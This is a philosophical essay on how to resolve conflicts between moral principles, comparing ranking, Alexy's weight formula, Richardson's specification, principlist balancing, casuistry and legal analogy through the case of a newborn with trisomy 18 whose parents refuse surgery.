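Once people accept a ranking of principles, they can state it and check whether someone has followed it. But a strict ranking gives strange results when a trivial breach of the higher principle would do enormous good. If avoiding harm always came first, for example, no surgeon could cut anyone open. Counting an operation as harmful only if it leaves the patient worse off overall would avoid this, but the surgeon would still have to weigh its pain against its benefits.

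People also rank the principles differently. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, Beauchamp quotes the British physician Thomas Percival, who wrote in 1803 that a patient loses his right to the truth if hearing it might kill him. Percival put the patient's welfare above his right to know. Engelhardt ranks them in the opposite order, and Beauchamp says medical ethics has generally moved from welfare towards self-determination. Anyone defending the modern view needs an argument for it. Neither ranking helps much with the newborn, who has no wishes about her treatment. Her parents' authority over her is different from her autonomy and would need its own place in the list.

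### Sidgwick's demand for a higher principle

Henry Sidgwick went further and argued that we need a single principle to decide every conflict. He was developing an argument from John Stuart Mill, who thought that morality must have one ultimate "umpire" and that the principle of utility was the only candidate. Richardson identifies the assumption behind the argument, which Sidgwick called the principle of superior validity. According to this principle, when two considerations conflict, we can resolve the conflict rationally only by appealing to a third that is more general and better supported than either. If the considerations we appeal to can also conflict, we must keep appealing to higher ones until we reach one that has no rivals.

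On this view, the newborn's physician can't rationally choose between relieving pain and respecting the parents unless she can use a more general principle to work out why each matters and how much. A utilitarian would have her estimate how the girl, her parents and everyone else would fare under each choice.

It isn't obvious why the deciding consideration has to be more general. Suppose the physicians learn that the parents refused surgery because they had misunderstood what it involved. That is a fact about one conversation, and it may be enough to end the conflict. Richardson also cites Rawls's view that people can work "from both ends", revising principles in light of judgements about cases and judgements in light of principles. Someone who reasons like this can resolve a conflict without a supreme principle, by finding the answer that fits best with everything else she believes.

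Even if Sidgwick was right, he still relied on intuition. He thought the principle that each person's good matters equally was self-evident, so he used intuition to support the principle that decides the conflict rather than to decide the conflict directly. A defender of the weak form of the replacement claim can accept this, because she allows intuitions about general principles. But she must then accept whatever the principle implies for the newborn, even if everyone on the ward finds it monstrous.

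### Alexy's arithmetic

Robert Alexy, the legal philosopher whose rules of argument Habermas borrowed, tried to make weighing itself more explicit. He was interested in how constitutional courts decide between conflicting rights. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), he set out what he called the weight formula:

Relative weight = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The top line concerns the principle that an act would infringe, and the bottom line concerns the principle that counts in favour of the act. I₁ is how seriously the act would interfere with the first principle, and I₂ is how important it is to satisfy the second. Each scores 1 if it is light, 2 if it is moderate and 4 if it is serious. W is how much a principle matters independently of the case. R is how reliable the factual assumptions are, scored 1 if they are certain, ½ if they are plausible and ¼ if they are merely not evidently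 false. If the result is above 1, the first principle outweighs the second and one should not do the act. If it is below 1, the second outweighs the first. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate.

Suppose the newborn's surgeon and parents use the formula to decide whether to operate. They agree that prolonging life and not causing pain matter equally in the abstract, so W cancels out, and at first they ignore R. The parents call the pain of surgery serious and the extra life a moderate benefit. They get 4 ÷ 2 = 2 and conclude that the surgeon should not operate. The surgeon thinks the team can control most of the pain and that extra months are a serious benefit to someone with so little time. She gets 2 ÷ 4 = ½ and concludes that she should operate.

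Now they take account of the evidence. They agree that the operation will certainly cause pain but will only plausibly lengthen the girl's life, because her heart may fail anyway. The parents' result rises to 4 ÷ (2 × ½) = 4. The surgeon's becomes 2 ÷ (4 × ½) = 1, a stalemate. So on her own scores, the surgeon no longer has a case for operating against the parents' wishes. Anyone can check this argument, and it might well change her mind.

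But nobody calculated the scores. Alexy thought people could give reasons for them, and to some extent they can. For example, he argued that health warnings on tobacco interfere only lightly with tobacco companies' freedom, since a ban on sales would interfere much more. The surgeon could similarly argue that one operation is less of a burden than six. Both comparisons are within a single value, and it is much harder to explain why a moderate amount of pain should get the same score as a moderate gain in life. Alexy answered that judges can ask how important each consideration is from the point of view of the constitution. A hospital has no such constitution, and the parents and surgeon disagree about what one should contain.

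The choice of numbers also matters. If "serious" scored 3 instead of 4, the surgeon would get 2 ÷ (3 × ½), or about 1.3, and the stalemate would become a reason not to operate. Alexy preferred to double the numbers because he thought the case against interfering with a principle strengthens at an increasing rate as the interference becomes more serious. That is a sensible judgment about what matters, but he could not have derived it from arithmetic.

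In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richardson raises a more basic doubt about the strength and weight of duties. In Ross's accident case, we may say that the duty to help is stronger than the duty to keep the promise. Richardson thinks this only embellishes the conclusion that the man ought to help, since we don't measure the two duties before reaching it. We could leave out strength and say that fidelity requires him to keep the promise, beneficence requires him to help, and taking both into account he ought to help.

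If the physicians decide against surgery and then write down 4 and 2 because those numbers support their decision, they have added nothing to their reasons. The scores help justify the decision only if the physicians can settle them before reaching a verdict, on a scale that represents everything relevant to the choice. Scores might also be useful for checking consistency. If a surgeon scores the pain of this operation as moderate but the same pain as serious for another child, her colleagues can ask her to explain the difference. She may have a good explanation, since a consideration can matter more in one situation than in another.

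### Richardson's alternative

Richardson wanted a way to resolve conflicts between principles without weighing them. He didn't deny that people can balance principles intuitively, but he objected to the "arbitrariness and lack of rational grounding" of doing so, in a passage that Furlan quotes. He proposed specification instead, in which people replace or supplement a general norm with a narrower version that tells them what to do and no longer conflicts with their other norms.

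A new norm has to meet certain conditions to count as a specification of an old one, which Furlan sets out:

1. Anything that satisfies the new norm must also satisfy the old one, if we read both as though they had no exceptions.
2. The new norm must add something of substance, such as when, where, why, how, by whom or to whom someone should do the act. It isn't enough to rearrange the logic of the old norm or attach an exception.
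3. What it adds must be relevant to the old norm.

"Relieve patients' pain by giving morphine after operations" meets all three conditions for being a version of "Relieve patients' pain". Anyone who follows the narrower norm also follows the wider one, and the added clause explains how to do it. "Relieve patients' pain on days when the lift is working" would fail because the lift has nothing to do with why pain matters.

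These conditions are stricter than they look. Beauchamp and Childress offered "Follow a patient's advance directive whenever it is clear and relevant" as a specification of respect for autonomy. An advance directive is a document in which a person states what treatment she wants if she can no longer decide for herself. DeMarco and Ford explain why this example probably fails Richardson's test. Suppose a woman signs a directive refusing a ventilator, later changes her mind, and loses the ability to decide before rewriting it. A doctor who follows the directive obeys the rule but doesn't respect her autonomy. Richardson said that connecting respect for autonomy with following directives takes a fairly complex argument, so it involves more than filling in details.

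DeMarco and Ford mention a repaired version that requires doctors to respect autonomy *by* following a clear and relevant directive. This version meets the first condition, because a doctor who disregards the patient's autonomy no longer complies with it. But it gives no guidance when the directive and the patient's latest wishes differ. Still, Richardson's objection is a good example of discursive justification. He found a mistake in a rule that sounds obviously right, and anyone can confirm the mistake by imagining the woman who changed her mind.

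A norm can meet these conditions for specifying another norm and still be a bad one. Richardson uses coherence to judge whether it is good. Beauchamp, who follows him here, writes that a specified principle is acceptable if it increases the mutual support among norms that people already accept on reflection. His example is a physician who treats patients and also does research on them. Her duty as a clinician to act in the interests of her present patients can conflict with her duty as a scientist to produce knowledge for future ones. One could specify her duties by forbidding her to use her own patients in research. If that prevented research that was good for everybody, one could instead let her do both as long as she tells her patients about both roles and any conflict between them. The second norm fits better with the duty to find treatments, and it still protects her patients from being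 used without their knowledge.

Specifying what a value means can sometimes remove a conflict without anyone having to decide which value matters more. *On value compatibility* discusses equal moral concern in distributing COVID-19 vaccines. Equal concern could mean, among other things, spending the same on everyone, giving equal access to people with equal needs, or making everyone equally healthy. The first meaning conflicts with putting the frailest people first, but the second doesn't. The planners still need some reason to think that equal concern requires equal access for equal need, because if they simply picked the least inconvenient meaning, they would be giving up on equality while still claiming to follow it.

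### A norm about killing newborns

In the case of the malformed newborn that Richardson discussed in 1990, the parents wanted to withhold nutrition and hydration. He specified the norm against deliberate killing so that it no longer conflicted with the norms about parents' choices and benefiting patients. In his version, which DeMarco and Ford quote in full, there are three parts:

- It is generally wrong to directly kill innocent human beings who have become self-conscious.
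- It is also generally wrong to directly kill those who could become self-conscious and would not be better off dead.
- It is not generally wrong to directly kill human beings who fall into neither group.

Richardson's first condition makes more sense for prohibitions if it concerns the acts they forbid. Richardson's own example then meets the condition, because every killing that the narrower norm forbids is one that the original norm also forbade. If "satisfying" a prohibition meant obeying it, the example would fail, because someone who kills a newborn in the last group breaks the original norm against killing but not the new one.

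On that reading, though, it is easy to meet. One could "specify" the norm against killing by forbidding people to kill anyone over five feet tall. Whether a specification is acceptable then depends almost entirely on whether the added clauses are relevant, and whether self-consciousness is relevant to the wrongness of killing is a moral question. Someone who thinks that every human life is equally sacred would say that Richardson has abandoned the norm. DeMarco and Ford complain that he gives almost no argument for the new one. He presents the reasoning in the voice of the baby's mother, who simply regards the new norm as what respect for her newborn amounts to.

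Furlan thinks it is contradictory for Richardson to want a specified norm both to stay true to the original and to change its content. Many norms can do both. For example, an instruction to give morphine after operations differs in content from an instruction to relieve pain, but a doctor who follows it is still relieving pain. Furlan's objection is more persuasive for the norm about newborns, because the new norm permits something that the old one counted against.

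Carson Strong objected that Richardson's norms don't settle a realistic case. The girl with trisomy 18 is not yet self-conscious, and whether she could become so is unclear, since "severe cognitive impairment" covers a wide range. If she could, the physicians have to decide whether she would be better off dead, which is close to the question they started with. They also have to decide whether withdrawing artificial nutrition counts as directly killing her.

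Richardson recognised that "better off dead" was vague, so he instead specified the norm about parents to say that physicians should respect parents' reasonable choices about their children as long as these respect the children's rights. According to DeMarco and Ford, Strong replied that we don't know what rights a newborn has in a case like this. Whether the girl's parents may refuse the operation depends on whether she has a right to it. To find out, the physicians would have to compare how much the operation would help her with how much it would hurt, which they had hoped to avoid by using the norm. Strong added that rights are often not absolute, so even if she has this right, her parents' wishes might sometimes outweigh it.

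Richardson could specify "rights" and "better off dead" further. He never claimed that one round would be enough, and he expected many practitioners and theorists to develop the norms together over time. But a more precise norm doesn't justify itself. Consider two candidates:

- Parents may refuse surgery for a newborn who will probably die within a year.
- Parents may refuse surgery for a newborn who will probably spend most of her life in pain.

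Both candidates are relevant and easy to understand, but they give different answers for a baby who will probably die within a year without much pain. The physicians can't choose between them by checking whether each one is a specification. They could ask which fits better with their other norms, but a physician who cares most about pain and one who cares most about length of life may each find that their own candidate fits better.

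### Is balancing hidden inside the norm?

DeMarco and Ford think that people who specify norms are balancing without admitting it. Someone who writes an exception for babies who would be better off dead must have compared the value of living with the burdens of a particular life. They note that Richardson also weighs considerations against one another in his most detailed example, which asks whether a person may use disposable nappies despite the damage to the environment. The finished norm does not record this weighing, so a doctor who looks up a norm about such babies will not see how much weight the people who wrote it gave to the parents' authority, the severity of the condition, the chance that treatment will work, the child's likely quality of life, or the uncertainty about all of these.

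The complaint about lost reasons is easy to remedy. A hospital can print its reasons next to the rule, as a court publishes an opinion with its judgment. A doctor with an unusual case can then check whether the reasons still apply. The claim that people balance principles while they are making the norm is more serious, because recording the reasons would not change that.

Richardson accepts what he calls contextual balancing, which the content of a single principle requires. For example, a surgeon applying "do no harm" has to consider harms and benefits together. He objects to global balancing, in which people compare different principles with no common scale, and calls it "an excuse for laziness". DeMarco and Ford answer that the distinction doesn't help. Before a brain operation, a surgeon applying only "do no harm" may have to compare the risk of death with changes in behaviour, loss of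 movement and financial cost, also with no common scale. They seem right. Richardson would need to explain why comparing a changed personality with a shorter life is acceptable when both are harms, but lazy when one of them falls under another principle.

DeMarco and Ford prefer deliberative balancing, in which people weigh principles openly and give their reasons. Suppose parents refuse a treatment on religious grounds, even though their child will certainly die without it and it has few risks or burdens. One can argue for treating the child on the grounds that parents are responsible for protecting their children, that death is an extremely serious harm, and that the risks are no greater than those people accept in everyday life. These reasons also show when the conclusion might change. If the treatment were painful and unlikely to work, the parents' objection would count for more.

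The point about parents' responsibility is a reason for weighing the principles this way, not just a restatement of the verdict. If parents have authority over their children mainly so that they can look after them, it makes sense that the authority weakens when they use it in a way that will let a child die. Someone who disagreed would have to say what else parental authority is for. Ross explains in much the same way why lying to a habitual liar is less serious than lying to a friend.

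Beauchamp's norm for the same kind of conflict forbids doctors to disrespect a parental refusal unless the refusal is abuse or neglect, or violates a right of the child. A doctor can apply it quickly in a clear case. In a less clear one, she has to decide whether the refusal is neglect, and to do that she needs the considerations about risk and benefit that DeMarco and Ford state openly. They also observe that the norm seems to break Richardson's rule against simply adding exceptions.

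They think intuitive balancing, where people give no reasons, may be sensible when the values are nearly equal, provided that everyone knows it is happening and can object. They also want people to admit the downsides of a decision. If the newborn's team decides against surgery, it should acknowledge that the girl may lose some months she could have enjoyed.

### Beauchamp and Childress's conditions

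Beauchamp and Childress use both methods, specification mainly to develop policies and balancing mainly to reach judgements in particular cases. Reichlin (2026) places them partly in Ross's intuitionist tradition, though he also finds the influence of Rawls and Frankena. They concede that some intuitive weighing is unavoidable, but they think conditions can reduce it. Tomlinson, in *Balancing Principles in Beauchamp and Childress*, discusses the five conditions from the 1994 edition of their textbook, and *Challenging Operations*, a paper on humanitarian aid, lists a sixth from the 2009 edition. Someone who infringes one norm in order to follow another must meet all of them:

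1. She can offer better reasons for following the overriding norm than for following the one she infringes.
2. She has a realistic prospect of achieving her moral objective.
3. No morally preferable alternative is available.
4. She infringes the norm as little as she can while still achieving her main goal.
5. She tries to minimise the bad effects of infringing it.
6. She treats everyone affected impartially.

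Tomlinson argues that these conditions don't help with balancing itself. The first begs the question if "better reasons" include the judgement that one norm outweighs the other. The next four help people find a plan that infringes fewer norms or infringes them less. His example is compulsory HIV testing for couples about to marry, which several American states once required. Beauchamp and Childress objected that the tests found few cases that voluntary testing couldn't find more efficiently, and that counselling would protect spouses and children better. If so, nobody has to decide whether autonomy matters more than preventing infection, because there is a way to respect both. People face a real conflict only when no such plan exists, and by then they have already applied the conditions without resolving it.

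The sixth condition was not in the edition that Tomlinson discussed, and it doesn't resolve his objection. It would forbid a surgeon to operate on the newborn to get practice, but it gives no way to compare the girl's pain with her chance of living longer.

Tomlinson is less convincing when he says that balancing "marks the end of reasoned justification". Part of his evidence is that Beauchamp and Childress explain their verdicts very briefly. In one case, a patient tests positive for HIV but doesn't want to know the result. They say only that the physician was justified in telling him because of the possible consequences. They could have added that his sexual partners are at risk of a serious illness, that they can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and that he may take fewer precautions if he can go on hoping he is healthy. These are reasons for giving his wish less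 weight than usual, and one can check whether they are true.

Tomlinson makes a better point about a simpler example. A physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient will probably die unless she stays at work. *Compassionate Principlism* describes how Beauchamp and Childress would have her deliberate. She considers how urgently her son needs to go, whether they could go later, and whether another physician could take over. If nobody else can save the patient, she has a good reason to stay. Tomlinson objects that the patient's life is her reason for breaking the promise, but not a reason for the claim that saving a life matters more than keeping the promise, which Beauchamp and Childress take for granted.

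Hardly anyone would ask her to defend it. She could say that her son's disappointment will pass and that death is permanent, but this relies on the judgement that permanently losing everything is worse than a spoiled evening. That judgement is as secure as any in ethics, but it still seems to be an intuition. The easy cases are therefore as much of a problem as the hard ones for someone who wants stated reasons to do all the justifying, though people don't notice this because they agree about the easy cases.

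*Principlism's Balancing Act* (2020) maintains that specification and balancing both appeal to human goods and evils, and that Beauchamp and Childress therefore need a theory of the good, a general account of what makes a life go well. In the newborn's case, such a theory might help the physicians decide how much a short life with severe impairment is worth to the person living it. But they would then have to justify the theory, and people disagree about theories of the good at least as much as they disagree about surgery.

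### Rauprich's defence of specification

Oliver Rauprich thinks the critics have been too hard on specification and that Beauchamp and Childress have been too quick to agree with them. In *Specification and other methods for determining morally relevant facts*, he defends specification against Strong, who preferred to compare hard cases with settled ones. Rauprich argues that Strong's method is very similar to specification in structure and function, and that any account of applied ethics needs specification, or something close to it, to determine which facts about a case are morally relevant.

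The comparison with Strong is fair. Strong's verdict about the newborn relies on features such as how likely she is to survive and how severe her cognitive impairment will be. If these features justify his verdict, they ought to matter in other cases too, and one could write them into a norm. If "severe impairment" is too vague for Richardson's purposes, it should be too vague for Strong's. But this only shows that Strong is no better off than Richardson, and DeMarco and Ford could agree, since they think that both methods depend on balancing.

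Rauprich's point about relevant facts is more of a challenge to DeMarco and Ford, because the physicians have to know what to weigh before they can weigh it. Suppose one of them wants to consider the cost of the girl's care, or the effect on her brothers and sisters. The physicians must first decide whether these should count at all. They might agree that "act in the patient's interests" means setting aside other people's interests, at least at the bedside. That is a specification, and it excludes these considerations without weighing them against anything. So people who balance principles also need to specify them.

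Rauprich is therefore right that everyone needs something like specification, but it doesn't follow that specification is enough. The physicians could agree on a complete list of relevant facts about the girl and still disagree about whether these facts justify an operation.

### What each method leaves to intuition

The methods differ mainly in where a person has to rely on a judgement for which she has no further argument. Someone who ranks the principles, or who follows Sidgwick's single principle, relies on such a judgement once, when she adopts the ranking or the principle. If she can defend her choice only by saying that it seems true, she depends on an intuition about something general, which the weak form of the replacement claim permits. After that, she mostly needs facts and logic, but she can no longer object to a result because it seems terrible.

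With Alexy's formula or deliberative balancing, the judgement comes much later and concerns the case itself. People can give reasons for most of what they decide, and they can often narrow a disagreement down to a single comparison, such as whether three weeks of pain are worth a one-in-ten chance of surviving to a first birthday. If the surgeon thinks they are and has no further reason, that is an intuition about a particular case, and someone who accepts the weak form can't count it as a justification.

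It is harder to tell whether the weak form allows an intuition in favour of a specified norm. The weak form allows intuitions about general norms, but a norm about newborns with trisomy 18, major heart defects and parents who refuse surgery is hardly more general than a verdict on this one girl. Anyone who accepts that norm because it seems right is probably thinking about babies like her. A defender of the weak form has to say how general a norm must be before an intuition can support it, and it is difficult to see how to draw that line without being arbitrary.

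*Moral powers and the moral community* (Cruft, 2023) describes Richardson's later suggestion that the moral community can create new norms where morality was previously indeterminate, so the answer to a conflict isn't always there to be discovered. Two people start by working out together how one of them should respect a right that the other holds. Other people come to accept their solution, and eventually the moral community as a whole ratifies it. If this is possible, the physicians don't need an intuition that reveals which norm was correct all along. But the newborn can't work anything out with her surgeon, so somebody has to do it for her, and that person will need a reason to think the solution is fair to her.

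The physicians could also stop trying to decide how much each principle weighs. Beauchamp lists procedures and authorities among the ways to resolve a conflict between principles, and DeMarco and Ford suggest that when risks and benefits are close, a patient's own decision may settle the matter. By extension, the team might let the girl's parents decide if the considerations for and against surgery are nearly balanced. The team can state this principle and defend it with good reasons, since the parents know their own family and will have to live with the outcome. The physicians then don't have to judge which side is slightly weightier. But they still have to judge that the two sides are close, and a surgeon who is sure that the girl should have the operation will not agree that they are.

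## Does comparing cases avoid intuition?

When the physicians and parents can't agree on how much weight to give each principle, they could instead compare the newborn with babies whose treatment nobody disputes. Reasoning about a hard case by comparing it with settled ones is called casuistry. Catholic theologians practised it for centuries, but it got a bad name in the 1650s, when Blaise Pascal mocked the Jesuits for using it to excuse almost anything. In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), the bioethicist Albert Jonsen and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin argued that the Jesuits had used a good method badly.

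In the 1970s, Jonsen and Toulmin had both worked with an American national commission that drew up rules for research on human subjects. Its members had very different religious and philosophical views, but they usually agreed about particular kinds of experiment. They disagreed when they tried to explain why. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be surer of their verdicts on cases than of the principles behind them.

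### Paradigms and presumptions

A casuist starts from a paradigm case, whose verdict everyone involved accepts. They presume that similar cases deserve the same verdict unless someone points to a difference that rebuts this presumption. The casuist ranks other cases by how closely they resemble the paradigm. The less a case resembles it, the easier the presumption is to rebut.

In *Principles and Particularity*, Arras gives an example from research ethics. The paradigm is the Nazi doctors' experiments on hypothermia, which create a presumption against research on people who have not consented. Suppose the medical director of a nursing home wants to film residents with Alzheimer's disease at meals, to find out why they refuse food. The residents can't give informed consent. But they are patients, not prisoners awaiting execution, and the study involves watching them eat, not freezing them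 to death. Their families have agreed, and an ethics committee will supervise the work. A casuist could decide that these differences rebut the presumption, without first deciding how much consent matters in general.

Casuists put their confidence in judgments about paradigm cases. Arras observes that people are much surer that the Nazi experiments were wrong than they are of any theory about why, and that most would reject a theory that implied the experiments were acceptable. Even the weak form of the replacement claim rules out relying on such judgments.

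### Strong's two babies

Carson Strong, whose fuller version of the newborn's case this discussion has followed, developed a form of casuistry for use in hospitals. Jonsen compares a case with one paradigm and a line-up of intermediate cases. Strong uses at least two paradigms, which support different decisions. His procedure, as *Balancing in Ethical Deliberation* describes it, has four steps:

1. Identify the main values at stake and the possible courses of action.
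2. List the morally relevant ways in which cases of this kind can differ.
3. For each course of action, find a similar case in which it would clearly be justified.
4. Work out which of these paradigms the present case is closer to, and do what would be justified there.

In the newborn's case, the doctors can either operate on the girl's oesophagus or accept her parents' refusal. The relevant differences include how likely a baby is to survive and how much cognitive ability the baby will have.

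In Strong's paradigm case for operating, the infant also has oesophageal atresia, but his underlying condition is Klinefelter's syndrome, in which a boy has an extra X chromosome. Doctors expect him to have fairly mild physical abnormalities, an IQ 10 to 15 points lower than it would otherwise have been, and probably some behavioural problems, such as immaturity. If his parents refuse the operation, the doctors should override them.

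The paradigm case for accepting parents' refusal is an infant born without most of the brain (anencephaly) who also has oesophageal atresia. The baby will never be conscious and will almost certainly die very soon, so the parents may refuse treatment meant to prolong life.

Strong argues that the girl with trisomy 18 is closer to the anencephalic infant, because she is unlikely to survive for long and will have severe cognitive impairment. He concludes that her parents may refuse.

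### Where the intuitions come in

A colleague could inspect all of this and dispute any step. But Strong needs a verdict on each paradigm before he can compare anything with it. If someone asks why the doctors should override the parents of the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome, Strong could appeal to the purpose of parental authority and the good life this boy has ahead of him. But then a principle justifies the verdict. For the verdict to be a real starting point, it has to be an intuition about a particular case.

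Hardly anyone would dispute Strong's verdicts on his two paradigms, but agreement can be misleading. In the Belgian case report *Entre éthique et pratique*, Jankowski, Lefebvre and colleagues note that doctors long regarded trisomy 18 as lethal and offered only palliative care. A casuist then might have used trisomy 18 itself as the paradigm for accepting a refusal. Other apparent paradigms were never settled. DeMarco and Ford mention the 1976 Tarasoff case, in which a California court considered whether a therapist should break confidentiality after a patient credibly threatened to kill someone. The judges disagreed, and so do bioethicists.

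Strong also has to choose which features to compare. The girl and the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome both have an extra chromosome, which anencephalic infants usually don't. Nobody thinks this makes the girl's case closer to the boy's in any way that matters, but we can't learn that by counting shared features. Arras argues that casuists need norms of relevance, stated or unstated, to decide which group a case belongs to. He ridicules the idea that they could see the moral essence of a case without any general beliefs, calling it "immaculate perception".

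The description of a case can also influence the comparison. Arras points out that one person may describe withholding artificial nutrition as intentional killing, and another as the merciful withdrawal of a useless treatment. If the physicians accept the first description, they may look for paradigm cases among murders. Arras also discusses a burn patient who clearly and repeatedly asked to die. The legal scholar Robert Burt suggested that the patient was really asking whether the people around him still cared about him. If Burt is right, a casuist who classifies the case as "competent patient refuses treatment" has compared it with the wrong cases.

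Finally, someone has to judge which paradigm is closer. The girl's short life expectancy makes her more like the anencephalic infant, but she is more like the boy in that she can feel pain and settles when her mother holds her. Strong is right if survival matters more, but he may be wrong if being conscious at all matters more. The physicians had the same trouble comparing unlike considerations when they were balancing principles.

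DeMarco and Ford also suspect that if more paradigms were added, one with a different verdict could turn out to be closer than either of these. A casuist could add the case of a baby with severe cognitive impairment who will live for decades if surgeons repair her oesophagus. Most people would probably say that the surgeons should operate.

### What do the paradigms add?

DeMarco and Ford think Strong doesn't need his paradigms. He gives two reasons for accepting the parents' refusal, a poor chance of survival and severe impairment, and he could give both without mentioning any other baby. In their view, the seriousness of the girl's medical circumstances justifies accepting the refusal, and her likeness to the anencephalic infant adds nothing to that justification. Doctors who decided by likeness alone would ignore the details that separate her from both paradigms.

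They are right that likeness is not a further reason. Nobody should refuse to operate on a baby *because* she resembles somebody else. But a paradigm can help people find out how much a reason matters. A physician who isn't sure whether a lower IQ could justify withholding surgery may think about the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome and see that a loss of 10 to 15 points is nowhere near enough. She has then learned something about the weight of cognitive impairment that she couldn't have learned from the girl's file.

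Kagan (2001), in *Thinking about Cases*, observes that when we have no clear reaction to a case, or other people don't share our reaction, we usually turn to other cases to find out what we can plausibly say about the first. This makes the paradigms more useful than DeMarco and Ford allow. It also means that a casuist treats her intuitions about the paradigms as evidence.

### The dilemma about analogy

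Lawyers have long argued about whether judges who compare cases are reasoning in a special way. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander thinks they aren't. If a judge says that one case is like another, we can ask what makes them alike. If she has an answer, she is relying on a rule that she could apply directly. Otherwise, she is relying on a sense of likeness that she can't explain.

In *Bad Beginnings*, Alexander gives a simple example of the first possibility. One person drives a Toyota at 65 miles per hour, another an Acura at 65, and a third a Honda at 50. The rule "Drive 55 miles per hour" makes the Toyota driver like the Acura driver and unlike the Honda driver. Without a rule, we might as well group the drivers by the colour of their cars. Alexander calls people who accept the other possibility "mystics", because they believe legal training lets judges directly grasp which similarities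 matter.

Alexander (1998), in *The Banality of Legal Reasoning*, adds that the mystics treat this ability as infallible, since they let later judges reject an earlier case's reasons but not its comparison. Judges dissent and overrule one another, which suggests that they can misjudge likeness as well. Alexander thinks an earlier decision can affect a later one only by laying down a rule or by changing the facts, for example when people come to rely on it. Judges should take such changes into account in ordinary moral reasoning.

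Schauer and Spellman (2017), in *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, agree that analogical reasoning begins when someone perceives a similarity, but they argue that knowledge, training and experience shape which similarities people perceive. An experienced neonatologist may notice that the girl resembles a baby she treated ten years ago before she can say how the two are alike. If her earlier comparisons turned out well, her colleagues have some reason to take this one seriously. But they still can't check how it bears on the decision until she says what the resemblance is.

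Wright (2006), in *The Role of Intuition in Judicial Decisionmaking*, discusses the American judge Potter Stewart, who declined to define hard-core pornography but wrote "I know it when I see it". Wright thinks Stewart could have pointed to particular aspects of the film if pressed. He also thinks that every supposed alternative to intuition in the law, including analogy, depends on intuition at some point.

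### Brewer: finding a rule in examples

Scott Brewer, another legal philosopher, accepts that a good analogy needs a rule, but denies that this makes the examples unnecessary. A judge often doesn't know the rule when she begins. According to Alexander, who describes Brewer's account in detail before criticising it, she goes through several stages:

1. She is unsure which group of earlier cases the new one belongs with.
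2. She guesses a rule that would sort the earlier cases correctly. Brewer calls it an analogy-warranting rule.
3. She tests the rule against a rationale that would explain or justify it, and adjusts either of them until they fit each other and the cases.
4. She applies the rule to the new case.

One of Brewer's examples is a case from 1896, in which a thief stole goods from a passenger's cabin on a steamboat. Innkeepers were strictly liable for thefts from their guests' rooms, so they had to pay even if they had done nothing wrong. Railways were not strictly liable for thefts from sleeping cars. The court held that the steamboat company was liable, since its passengers paid for private rooms for much the same reasons as guests at an inn, and the company had similar opportunities to steal from them. A lawyer can challenge this reasoning by arguing, for instance, that sleeping cars offer the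 same opportunities.

We can apply Brewer's method to Strong's paradigms. Here are two rules that sort them correctly:

- Parents may refuse the operation if the baby will never be conscious.
- Parents may refuse the operation if the baby will probably die within a year.

Both rules allow the parents of the anencephalic infant to refuse, and neither allows the parents of the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome to do so. But the rules give different results for the girl with trisomy 18, who is conscious and will probably die within a year. The physicians can't use the paradigms to choose between the rules, because both rules fit them. They need a rationale, and they might disagree about that. One physician may think the purpose of the operation is to give a child experiences, however brief, while another thinks it is to give her a childhood.

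This is a good answer to the claim that anyone who relies on a rule could leave out the examples, because the examples are part of the evidence for the rule. It also helps discursive justification, since the physicians end up with a stated rule and rationale. But the method starts from verdicts on the examples. In law, those verdicts come from courts with the authority to give them, whereas in ethics somebody has to judge that they are correct.

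### Horty: precedent without a complete rule

John Horty, a philosopher and logician, shows how earlier cases can constrain a later one even if nobody has found a rule that covers them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his idea as precedents shifting the weights of the reasons in a new case. In the basic version of his model, a decision records which reasons favoured each side and which of them the court relied on. It ranks the reasons the court relied on above all the reasons on the losing side. Later courts may decide as they like, as long as they don't contradict a ranking.

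Suppose a hospital treats Strong's paradigms as precedents. We can use the sign ">" to mean "together outweigh":

- For the boy with Klinefelter's syndrome, {likely survival, good awareness} > {pain of surgery, parents' refusal}.
- For the anencephalic infant, {parents' refusal, no awareness} > {longer life}.

Each ranking still holds if we add reasons to the winning side or remove them from the losing side. So the hospital must also operate on another boy with the same prospects whose parents consent. But the girl with trisomy 18 is unlikely to survive, so the first boy's case doesn't require the hospital to operate on her. She has some awareness, so the anencephalic infant's case doesn't require it to accept a refusal. So the hospital can decide her case either way without contradicting itself.

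Suppose the hospital accepts her parents' refusal because they object and she is unlikely to survive. It has now ranked those two reasons together above the two for surgery, a longer life and some awareness. If another baby arrives with the same reasons on each side, the hospital can't operate against her parents' wishes. It could operate if her chances were better or if there were another reason for surgery. Lawyers call departing from a precedent because of such a difference "distinguishing" it. Rigoni (2014) argues that theories like Horty's explain this practice, which strict rule-based theories ignore, and that the usual objections to analogy apply at least equally to rule-based theories.

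Horty therefore offers a way out of Alexander's dilemma. People can check mechanically whether a decision contradicts an earlier one, so the hospital doesn't need a complete rule about newborns, and nobody has to sense how alike two babies are overall. However, people do need a list of reasons and must know which side each one favours. The basic model also assumes that a reason always favours the same side, which Jonathan Dancy would deny.

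Consistency with precedent also matters less in ethics than in law. DeMarco and Ford point out that a five-to-four court decision binds later courts as much as a unanimous one, whereas a narrowly decided case has little moral force. If the hospital wronged last year's baby by refusing to operate, refusing again this year would be consistent but would wrong this year's baby too.

### Rachels's bathtubs and the additive fallacy

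Philosophers often invent two cases that differ in only one respect to test whether the difference matters. James Rachels published a famous pair in 1975. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's retelling, both cases involve a man who will inherit the family house only if his young cousin dies before him. He hears a thump and finds the boy unconscious in the bath. In one case, the man turns on the tap and drowns him. In the other, the water is already running, and the man sits back and lets him drown.

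The man seems just as bad in both cases, so Rachels inferred that killing is not in itself worse than letting die. He was criticising doctors who would withhold treatment and let a patient die but would never give a lethal injection, so his argument bears directly on whether it matters how the newborn dies.

In a 1988 article, Shelly Kagan called the mistake in arguments like this the additive fallacy, which is the assumption that each factor adds a fixed amount to how good or bad an act is, whatever other factors are present. If that were true, a factor that made no difference between the two bathtub cases would make no difference anywhere. But factors can interact. Changing *b* always changes *a* + *b*, but it doesn't change *a* × *b* if *a* is zero. Similarly, the difference between killing and letting die might not matter when someone wants a child dead for money, but still matter when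 a doctor is trying to spare a baby pain.

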